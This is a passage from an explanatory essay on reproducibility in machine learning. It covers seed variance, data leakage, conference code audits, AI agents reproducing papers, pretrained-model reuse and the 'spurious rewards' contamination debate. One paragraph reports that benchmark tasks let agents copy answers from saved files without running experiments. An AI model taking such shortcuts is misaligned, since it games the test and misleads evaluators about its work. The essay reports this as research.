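In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement the methods of 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the authors' code. A paper generally passed if the new code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, with some leeway for large numbers. For example, a 300-fold speedup was close enough to a claimed 700-fold one. Raff succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%, and the year of publication made no significant difference.

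Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper. He reproduced papers more often when they stated their hyperparameters, and less often when they had many equations per page. He could not reproduce any paper that needed a computing cluster, which is a discouraging sign for research on large models. Papers with released code were reproduced no more often than the rest. Since Raff never read that code, this means only that authors who share code do not write noticeably more complete papers.

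Authors' help seemed to matter a great deal. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 for which he got a reply but only 1 of the other 24. The replies may have supplied missing details, or authors may be readier to answer when their papers are sound.

Raff took "rigor" to mean a grounded understanding of how and why a method works, and classified papers as theoretical if they gave proofs or mathematical reasons for their design. The theoretical papers were harder to reproduce than empirical ones, unless they also covered practical matters such as settings and ablations. So a paper can evidently explain its method but leave out what a reader needs to build it.

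All these figures come from one person, who chose papers partly out of personal interest and spent up to four and a half years on one of them. Another engineer might have a different success rate.

### How much of a result is luck?

Repeating a training run exactly requires fixing the random seed, the number a program uses to generate the initial weights and the order of the examples. But repeating the run with the same seed does not show how much the result depends on that seed.

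In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running animal, HalfCheetah, ten times with the same reinforcement learning method and settings, changing only the random seed. They averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the groups differed significantly on a standard statistical test (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will show larger differences than others, so the example doesn't show how often this happens. Still, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

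In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues measured how much chance affects results on five other tasks, including image classification and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. They varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 runs for each. The choice of examples for training and testing caused the most variance. The initial weights, which researchers vary more often, generally caused less than half as much. Repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much variance as changing the initial weights.

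The choice of test examples matters because test sets are small. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard deviation of its score is about

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model with 90% accuracy, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.95 percentage points on 1,000 test questions and 0.3 points on 10,000. The formula agreed well with the variation that Bouthillier and colleagues measured. On their tasks, the total variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next.

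Averaging several runs helps less than one might expect if they all use settings from the same search, because a lucky or unlucky search affects every run. If a single run has variance V and the runs have correlation ρ, the average of k runs has variance

V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

If the correlation between runs is ρ = 0.5, averaging a thousand of them still leaves about half the variance of a single run, the same as averaging two independent runs. Bouthillier and colleagues saw this effect when they changed only the initial weights between runs. Even on the most favourable task, the average of these runs never became more reliable than the average of two runs with separate hyperparameter searches.

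They then simulated a researcher who accepts a new method if it beats the old one by at least a typical published gain. With one run per method, the researcher accepted about 10% of methods that were no better and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. A better rule was to run both methods on many random splits of the data and count how often the new one won. This rule wrongly accepted about 5% and missed about 30%.

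### Errors that survive every rerun

More runs do not reveal leakage, which occurs when information that would be unavailable in real use gets into training or testing. Suppose 30% of the test photographs also appear in the training data, and the network has memorized them. If it gets 70% of new photographs right, it will score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%. Anyone who reruns the code will also get about 79%.

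In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University published a survey of leakage in sciences that use machine learning. The survey collected mistakes that other people had already found, affecting 294 papers in 17 fields, so it gives no estimate of how common leakage is. Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars, in which several papers had reported that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. When they corrected the errors in those papers, the advantage disappeared.

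### What authors release, and whether it works

NeurIPS introduced a code policy and a reproducibility checklist in 2019. By the organizers' count, the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about three quarters a year later. In 2018, Joelle Pineau had started a yearly challenge that invited people to reproduce published work. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the challenge became an official track of the conference in 2026. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) page lists 16 accepted papers, which is few for a conference that accepted more than 3,400 papers the year before.

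In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to check what authors had released with a sample of NeurIPS 2025 papers. Of the 687 papers it could fully check, 33% came with code, data and trained weights. Another 44% came with code and data but no weights, and 13% used public data but came without code.

Released code is often incomplete. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. Of these papers, 87 had at least some released code, but only 8 had code the agent could find for every result it traced. It reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or code that differed from the paper's description. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these reports and judged 1.7% wrong and another 8.3% trivial.

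Two projects in 2026 went further and ran the experiments. SAI, a company that reviews research, audited all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML, another leading conference. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), reports that 104 of them had open code and that SAI completed 105 reproductions. SAI confirmed more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only 8. These counts are out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, according to *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026). One paper reported training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the figure for the released model was 6.31%. Four others depended on models that are no longer online, so nobody can repeat those experiments.

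In the other project, a public event, 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 ICML papers in 19 days. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that they fully reproduced 266 papers (about 12%) and verified at least one claim in 51%. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so one failed attempt by an agent is weak evidence against a paper.

These rates are far below Raff's 63.5%, but they don't show that papers have got worse. Raff could return to a difficult paper for years, used a different standard of success, and chose which papers to attempt. The median cost of a full reproduction in SAI's audit was about $8,900, and 17 papers would each have cost more than $100,000. Some attempts may have failed simply because the checkers couldn't afford a full reproduction.

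### How well do AI agents reproduce papers?

Agents have become very good at rerunning code that works. In the hardest version of the CORE-Bench test, an agent receives a paper's code, data and a short description file, and has to install everything, run it and answer questions about the results. The best score was around 20% when the test came out. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from December 2025, reports a score of 95%. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found 20 tasks with shortcuts that let an agent copy the answer from a saved file without running the experiment. They corrected the test and measured 100% for the best agent. In a small randomized trial with 20 papers, an agent's help cut the time people needed by more than half.

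Agents do worse when they have to write the code. PaperBench gives them 20 machine learning papers without the original code and awards partial credit. When the benchmark was released in 2025, the best agent scored 21.0%. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* page now lists 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, possibly on a different version of the test.

Two newer tests count complete successes. Salunkhe and colleagues gave agents 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, with whatever the authors had released. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) has 93 tasks, mostly from other sciences such as photonics and chemistry.

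| Test | What the agent receives besides the paper | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench (corrected version) | Code and data that people had already run | 100% |
| RECLAIM | Code, data and weights | 41% |
| RECLAIM | Code and data | 27% |
| RECLAIM | Data only | 15% |
| PaperBenchX | Specialist scientific software | 14% |

The fall from 100% to 41% has at least two causes. CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code its designers had run successfully in less than 45 minutes, while RECLAIM uses papers largely as their authors left them. RECLAIM's four agents also used weaker models than the best available. Their most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their allotted computing time, so a lack of time was not the main obstacle. PaperBenchX did include leading models, such as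 GPT-6 Astra, but 71 of its 93 tasks were solved by none of them.

An agent that reproduces a result may still be poor at judging whether the result is correct. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents after each task how confident they were. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%, and their ratings distinguished correct answers from wrong ones no better than guessing.

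### Progress without explanation

A field may be able to advance without explanations if its results are easy to copy and rerun. David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford University, made the best-known case for this in *Data Science at the Singularity*, a 2023 essay. He attributes the speed of machine learning to "frictionless reproducibility". Researchers share their data, along with code that anyone can run from start to finish, and they compete on common tasks with an agreed score and a public ranking. Someone can then download the leading entry, change one part, and see whether the score rises. If it does, they can publish the new version without explaining why the change helped, and the next person starts from there.

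There is good evidence that years of trial and error against a single score produced real improvements in image recognition. In 2019 Recht and three colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, the dataset behind much of the field's progress, to check whether years of competition over public rankings had produced leading models that suited only the original test set. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and those that had gained most on the old images had also gained most on the new ones.

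The procedure is less reliable for small gains. When results vary between runs by as much as a typical improvement, a ranking based on single runs will often reflect luck, and the next researcher will build on a change that did nothing.

People who copy code also copy its peculiarities. Henderson and colleagues compared three public implementations of TRPO, the method from their seed experiment, on HalfCheetah. With the same hyperparameters, the average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. A team that downloaded the weakest version would have had a very easy baseline to beat.

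Shared libraries can spread a mistake much further. Popular libraries implemented weight decay for Adam by adding a term to the gradient. In plain gradient descent this shrinks every weight by the same proportion, but Adam also divides the added term by the typical size of each parameter's gradient. A weight whose gradients are typically around 10 would therefore shrink about a hundred times more slowly than an equal weight whose gradients are around 0.1. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter pointed this out in 2017 and proposed AdamW, which applies the decay separately. Rerunning the old code could not have revealed the problem, because it did the same thing every time.

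Sharing does make such errors easier to find once somebody looks. Kapoor and Narayanan needed other people's data and code to correct the civil war studies. But corrections do not spread as easily as code. In *Position* (2025), Donoho and others propose that machine learning conferences add a track for refutations and critiques. They argue that flawed papers, especially prize-winning ones, draw effort away from more careful work and become the basis for later research.

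### What a rerun can show

Researchers have reproduced the benefit of batch normalization thousands of times, but those results didn't show that the 2015 explanation for it was wrong. Rerunning an experiment keeps everything the same, so it can't show which part of a method produces the result. Santurkar and colleagues had to deliberately change one thing to test the explanation.

Reproduction rates therefore neither confirm nor refute Rahimi's claim that people use methods without a rationale. Low rates do suggest that some folklore may concern effects that do not exist, such as a gain that disappears with a different seed, and trying to explain those effects would waste effort.

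Shared code and data also make explanations easier to test. The tests of batch normalization, for example, used standard networks and datasets. The sharing that Donoho praises supports the kind of experiment that Rahimi and Recht asked for, if researchers use it to find causes as well as to raise scores.

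## What do researchers gain and lose by starting from a pretrained model?

Researchers share trained models as well as code and data. Someone who starts from a pretrained model skips the most expensive part of the work but inherits the effects of many decisions that other people made and may never have written down.

### Why reuse works

A network that learns to recognize a thousand kinds of object has to detect edges, textures and shapes before it can tell a dog from a cat. The same features help with many other images. A language model that learns to predict the next word likewise picks up grammar, facts and some arithmetic. Using what a network learned on one task for another is called transfer learning.

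Starting from a pretrained model saves a lot of compute because the compute needed for training grows in proportion to the amount of data. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about 3.9 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes about 1/390,000 as much compute.

LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, also reduces the number of weights to train. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to a weight matrix. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. Two thin matrices, 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, have 131,072 weights in total, or 0.8% as many.

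### Early tests of pretraining

By 2018, most people who built object detectors, programs that locate objects in photographs, started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. According to *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), conventional wisdom had come to hold that detectors were hard to train from scratch, although older detectors had used no pretraining.

Kaiming He and two colleagues tested this belief by starting from random weights and training for longer, changing little else. Their detectors matched the pretrained ones, even with a tenth of the training images. Pretraining had sped up early training without improving the final accuracy. Stopping the comparison when the pretrained network has finished learning would hide this, because the other network is still improving.

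In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested whether starting from ImageNet weights helps in medical imaging, using two large datasets, one of chest X-rays and one of retinal photographs. Pretraining improved accuracy very little, and small, simple networks did about as well as the standard large ones. Some of the benefits of pretraining came from the scale of the weights, which researchers can reproduce in a randomly initialized network without copying any learned features.

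Later work narrowed this conclusion. *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021) found that transfer to medical images could be very effective when the pretraining was large enough. The older results still make sense for the cases they covered, where researchers had plenty of labelled images for the new task. Pretraining matters most when labelled data are scarce. Language models are an extreme case, because hardly any narrow task comes with enough text to learn a language from scratch.

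### How common is reuse?

Most public models are on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish one. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million of them and traced family trees linking fine-tuned models to their parents, the models they were adapted from. Judging by their descriptions, two models with the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. People who adapt the same model therefore seem to change it in similar ways.

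*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counted downloads rather than models. Fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads, models with continued pretraining for 16%, and quantized models, which store their weights with fewer digits, for 4%. About 7% of downloads went to models that had been modified in these ways at least twice. R1-Distill, the small model behind many of the reinforcement learning results described earlier, is an example of repeated modification. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning a mathematics model from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and other groups then trained it further.

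These models are poorly documented. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarizes two surveys of the site. One covered 1.82 million models and found that 96% had descriptions with at least one important field missing or wrong. The other covered 159,000 models and found that only 14% had their training data disclosed and 32% had a licence specified.

### What comes with the weights

An undisclosed dataset can affect a model long after pretraining. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that social biases from pretraining persist through fine-tuning. It also describes how OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts after its image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". This made the pictures more varied but left the model's bias in place.

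The user also inherits the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It usually keeps a common English word as one token but may split a word in a less common language into many. Text in that language then takes more computation and reaches the model's input limit sooner. Replacing the tokenizer is difficult because the model has learned a separate list of numbers for every token.

Researchers who start from a pretrained model also inherit any earlier tuning, which their own fine-tuning may undo. Biderman and colleagues point to studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. A team that adapts a chatbot to answer questions about cooking could therefore make it more willing to answer dangerous questions.

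Two pretrained models with the same test score can respond very differently to further training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two checkpoints, or saved versions, from the same OLMo 2 training run that each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. A researcher who tried a new training method on only the first checkpoint might conclude that the method was useless.

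### Random rewards that raised scores

A series of experiments showed how badly such a conclusion can go wrong. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model specialized for mathematics. They used GRPO, the method described earlier that compares several answers to the same problem. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The researchers replaced the usual reward for correct answers with increasingly useless ones.

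| Reward | Which answers earned it | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that matched the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that matched the model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, chosen by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put something in a box, as the prompt asked | 13.8 |

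Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, but training with them produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. General-purpose Qwen models also improved with most of the rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random or incorrect rewards and often got worse.

This matters because many groups had tested their methods mainly on Qwen. Shao and colleagues listed ten recent papers that based their conclusions mainly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They retested two published methods that use very little information about correct answers. One rewards agreement with the model's own majority vote on the test questions, and the other trains on a single example. Both consistently improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not improve the other models tested.

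#### Answers written as code

Shao and colleagues looked for something Qwen2.5-Math-7B already did that training could make more frequent. They found that 65% of its answers contained Python code, although it couldn't run code. It wrote a program and then predicted its output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for those without. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%.

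The two numbers could have risen together by coincidence, so the researchers also changed the behaviour directly. They made each model begin its answer with a statement that it would use Python.

| Model | MATH-500 score, usual prompt | Score when made to start with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |

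A habit that helps one model can therefore hurt its close relative. Qwen2.5-7B also wrote code often, but did better without it.

Writing code does not explain all of the improvement. When the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward still raised its MATH-500 score by as much as before. They suspected that training also encouraged other useful habits in the model, such as repeating itself less.

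#### How can a random reward have an effect?

GRPO subtracts the average reward, so random rewards discourage about as many answers as they encourage. If most of the model's answers are correct, most answers in both groups are correct, so the correctness of the rewarded answers doesn't explain why random rewards work.

Shao and colleagues attributed the effect to clipping, which limits how much a word's probability may change in one round of updates. With the usual limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.10 can rise only to 0.12. For a word at 0.85, the cap would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never stops it from rising. Over many random updates, this favours words that were already likely, and the model does more of what it did before. When the researchers removed the limit, the rise in scores and code use did not reappear within 650 steps, although results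 in further runs went up or down by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the opposite. In their runs with the same model, scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of words, and they calculated that its effect was at least 17 times smaller than the effect of the ordinary random updates. They concluded that clipping mainly makes the model's choice of words less varied, which can help or harm. The runs were too erratic for either set of experiments to settle the matter.

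### Had the model seen the test?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler explanation. Qwen's training data may have included the test problems and their answers, a form of leakage called contamination. Random rewards would then make the model better at retrieving memorized answers.

To check, they gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the model completed the rest word for word.

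| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

On MATH-500, Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. One example broke off after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen supplied the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Nobody could work out that condition from the part Qwen received. Qwen failed on the two newest tests, which appeared after its training, so memorization is by far the most likely explanation.

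That still doesn't prove that memorization caused the gains from random rewards. Wu and colleagues therefore generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, such as long strings of fractions and powers. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems and none on ten-step problems. These results support contamination as the explanation, though the new problems were also of a different kind from those in MATH-500, and Qwen answered only a few of them exactly right before training.

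Results in *Spurious Rewards* support the same conclusion. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised the model's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the model's training, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

#### A low starting score

Part of the gain may have come from a poor choice of prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, a set of markers around the user's question, greatly lowered the model's score before reinforcement learning. Much of the apparent improvement from reinforcement learning only restored the score the model had reached without the template.

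Shao and colleagues had used Qwen's default prompt. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they report that replacing it with an irrelevant one raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without training. Training with random rewards had raised it by 21.4. So the model could already do much better without reinforcement learning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized scores and found discrepancies. This is the weak-baseline problem again, with the prompt as the untuned setting.

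#### Contamination becomes harder to find

Further training can also hide contamination. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers deliberately fine-tuned a small Qwen model on test problems, then measured how well a standard detector could tell those problems from unseen ones, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The detector scored 91.5% at first. After the model went through 280 steps of reinforcement learning, the detector was close to guessing, while the model's test scores had gone up. Someone who downloads only the final model may have no practical way to tell that its scores are inflated.

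### Competing explanations in 2026

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorized answers inside Qwen. They ran the original model but replaced one layer's values with those from a version trained on spurious rewards. For layers up to 20, this restored many of the correct answers gained through that training, but the effect dropped suddenly at layer 21. The same procedure had little effect in Llama. They also strengthened or weakened particular units in the relevant layers, which raised or lowered scores on contaminated tests.

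That intervention is better evidence of a cause than the completion test. But scores also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, which Qwen had not memorized, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that training had taught the model to lay out its solutions better, so they don't attribute all of the gain to memorization.

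Chen and colleagues deny that contamination is the main cause. In their experiments, a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's answers improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before training broke down. QwQ-32B also improved. These are weak counterexamples because Chen and colleagues themselves report contamination on MATH-500 in both the original Llama and its teacher, and QwQ comes from the team that makes Qwen.

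They propose instead that strong models suffer less from random rewards. If c of the G answers to a problem are correct, random rewards cost the correct answers, on average,

c × (G − c) / G

units of encouragement compared with accurate rewards. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This helps explain why training is steadier for strong models. It does not explain why they improve, because accurate rewards would have given the correct answers exactly the same number of units. On average, random rewards remove all of the useful signal, however strong the model is.

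#### Gains without memorized answers

Mao and colleagues found the strongest evidence against contamination as a complete explanation. They trained OLMo 2 checkpoints on newly generated arithmetic word problems, which the model could not have memorized. The results depended heavily on how far into the original training run each checkpoint was saved.

An early checkpoint, after 34 billion tokens, gained less than a percentage point with either correct or random rewards. At the end of pretraining, accuracy started at 2.5%, and correct rewards raised it by 79.5 points on average, while random rewards added only 4.3. The next checkpoint came just 5 billion tokens later, during mid-training, a stage with more carefully chosen data. It started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised it by 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%.

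The effect was unreliable. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change with random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three.

Mao and colleagues tested Chen and colleagues' account directly in another experiment. They saved one set of answers with random rewards and trained both the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on it, so the mistakes and their rewards were the same for both. When the answers came from the mid-training model, the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Something in the starting model must explain that difference, because the answers were the same.

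The prompt also affected the results. When the researchers replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction may lead the model to produce its usual style of solution, which random updates can then strengthen by chance.

These results fit a broader version of what Shao and colleagues first suspected. Random rewards sometimes make a model rely more on something it can already do, and in Qwen's case that probably includes recalling test answers.

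The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the mechanism to future work. The abstract of the February 2026 version names clipping as the cause and adds that large gains on Qwen can come from rewards that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The paper's ICML summary recommends testing new methods on several model families and including random rewards as a control. If a new reward does no better than a random one, there is no reason to credit the new reward for the gains, whoever is right about the mechanism.

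### Many systems with the same fault

In 2021 Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, called the growing reliance of many systems on a few pretrained models "homogenization." Both improvements and defects in such a model can spread to every system built on it.

Suppose three hospitals use separate programs that each miss 5% of tumours, and the errors are independent. The chance that all three miss the same tumour is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If the programs share a pretrained model and make exactly the same mistakes, the chance is 1 in 20. Each program's accuracy is the same in both cases, so testing them one at a time would not reveal that they miss the same tumours.

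Real systems fall somewhere in between. Gupta and Joshi report a measurement for language models that judge other models' answers. Nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. By the usual formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Nine would be worth two at a correlation of about 0.44. Not all leading models have a common parent, so similar training data and methods may also produce shared errors. Using several models is therefore less of a safeguard than it seems.

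In the contamination tests, Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the shortened MATH-500 problems word for word, and the later Qwen3-8B also showed signs of having memorized them. A researcher who repeated an experiment on three Qwen models could therefore get three results that agree but share the same flaw. Comparing models from different families is a stronger check, as long as none was trained on another's outputs.

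### What open models make possible

A strong argument for reuse is that few universities can afford to pretrain a large language model, but many can fine-tune one or examine its weights. In the work on spurious rewards, for example, Shao and colleagues compared ten models from three families, and other groups could challenge their explanation within months because the weights were public. If each group had needed to pretrain its own model, the dispute would probably never have started, and the original gains on Qwen might have gone unquestioned for longer.

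Public weights are not enough to settle such disputes, however. Wu and colleagues had to infer from the model's behaviour that Qwen had seen MATH-500, because Alibaba had not released the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on OLMo 2's successor, argues that undisclosed data keep researchers from studying how pretraining affects reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's developers released the data, the code and a set of reinforcement learning problems from which they had removed anything that overlapped with earlier training data, so anyone can now test a reward on a model whose training data are public.

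The research group EleutherAI designed Pythia, a set of language models released in 2023, for such questions. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and differ mainly in size, because EleutherAI trained them all on public data in the same order. It also saved 154 checkpoints of each model, so researchers can look up what data a model had been trained on before a particular behaviour appeared.

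#### Studying the training run

Biderman and colleagues, some of whom worked on Pythia, argue that a science of AI has to explain how training produces a model's behaviour, and that studying the finished model is not enough. They object to the habit of waiting until a model is finished and then adding a correction, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2. They propose three increasingly difficult tests of understanding:

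- predicting a property of a model before its training ends, and ideally before it begins
- recognizing during training that something is going wrong, and correcting it
- choosing the desired properties in advance and designing a training procedure that produces them

Developers can already estimate a model's loss from smaller training runs, but they can seldom predict its biases or particular abilities. For example, nobody knows what share of women in the training pictures would make an image generator draw women in a given profession as often as they work in it, and using the profession's actual share does not work.

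Researchers have used this approach to make progress in areas such as memorization. Pythia's developers predicted that a model would be more likely to memorize text it read late in training. They found no effect of order in their first experiments, but later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. By studying models during training rather than only finished ones, other researchers found that models absorb new text most readily about 10–20% of the way through, even though they have more unused capacity before that.

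Checkpoints alone do not establish causes. OLMo 2's mid-training introduced better data while the learning rate fell to zero, so comparing checkpoints from before and after cannot separate the two effects. To do that, researchers have to repeat part of the run with only one of the two changed. Biderman and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind, in which researchers changed when a language model developed an internal representation of sentence structure. The model's later improvement in grammar shifted accordingly, which is good evidence that the representation led to the improvement.

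Biderman and colleagues accept that engineering has worked very well without such a science, but argue that engineers who cannot predict failures have to discover them one at a time, and that success at one scale offers limited guidance at the next. They also respond to the view that AI systems could do the research themselves, even if people do not understand the findings. They argue that this would produce better models faster without making their failures easier to foresee.

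In 2023, Biderman and others asked whether researchers could predict which passages a large model would memorize before fully training it. Checkpoints from partway through the model's training gave better predictions than smaller, fully trained models, but neither method was accurate enough, and the question is still open.

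## Does working without explanations slow innovation?

Rahimi, like Biderman and colleagues, thought the field would do better with a science of training. LeCun thought it was dangerous to attack people for lacking one, and the two argued about it in public shortly after Rahimi's 2017 talk.

### LeCun's argument and Rahimi's answer

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun argued that engineers have almost always built things before anyone could explain them. The steam engine came before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics, and the computer before computer science. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. If so, theory can't come first, because theorists don't know what to study until somebody has built it.

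He also argued that demanding theory does damage. A convex loss, such as Goh's bowl, comes with a guarantee that training can find the best solution, but a neural network's loss does not. According to LeCun, the demand for theory led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked. He compared people who stick to methods they can analyse to someone who searches for lost car keys under a street light, knowing they are somewhere else.

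Even if both arguments are right, they don't show that explanations are useless once a method exists. LeCun agreed that the field needed better understanding and had helped organize workshops that brought deep learning researchers and mathematicians together. He told Rahimi to work on the theory instead of complaining.

Rahimi replied that a colleague, Moritz Hardt, had given him the same advice a year earlier, and that the task was too big for a small group. He agreed that alchemical work speeds the field up and solves immediate problems, but thought the problem was "one of pedagogy". He said LeCun had probably become so good at building networks by running more experiments than almost anyone else. Newcomers, he said, hear about entire models rather than small parts they could learn from one at a time. He thought simple experiments and theorems would let experts pass on what they know.

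LeCun and Rahimi disagreed less than their tone suggests. LeCun was concerned with how fast the field produces new methods, and Rahimi with how many people can produce them. A field can advance quickly through the work of a few gifted experimenters while many others achieve less than they could. Neither offered evidence of how large these effects are.

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, responded to LeCun's car keys analogy in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018). He thought LeCun was right in one sense, since even Jack Edmonds, who helped define what counts as an efficient algorithm, had warned against letting a rigid criterion hold back useful algorithms that don't meet it. But Barak pointed out that someone who wants to understand the terrain, and not just find the keys, can sensibly start where the light is and work outwards. The two-layer linear network in Rahimi's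 talk is a starting point of this kind.

In *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár described innovation as the growth of a network of methods. Researchers can add a new method, such as batch normalization, or discover why a method works by connecting it to an older one. They can also fill an obvious gap by combining features that others have combined in similar ways. Huszár thought researchers celebrated new methods, spent most of their time filling gaps because it was the safest way to publish, and gave too little credit for explanations.

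Huszár also made the reverse of LeCun's complaint. Reviewers had once dismissed neural networks for lacking guarantees, but he said they now dismissed ideas that didn't match the best published scores. The first paper on GANs, the image generators mentioned earlier, was highly influential, but he thought nobody could publish it in 2017 because its pictures were no longer good enough.

Huszár was comfortable with methods that lack a theory, as long as people evaluate them rigorously and accept theoretical objections. He had found a theoretical fault in scheduled sampling, a technique for training networks that generate sequences. People answered that the technique had won a competition, so it must be correct. Huszár replied that it is a problem when a method works for reasons other than those its inventors gave. With batch normalization, though, it is hard to see what harm a wrong explanation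 has done.

### Did the demand for theory hold back neural networks?

LeCun's steam engine example is correct but incomplete. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and Sadi Carnot published the work that led to thermodynamics in 1824. But Watt had experimented on a small model engine and found that most of its steam went into reheating the cylinder, which cooled at every stroke, so he condensed the steam in a separate vessel. Watt's was a simple experiment with a stated reason, much like what Rahimi was asking for, and he did it without a general theory of heat engines.

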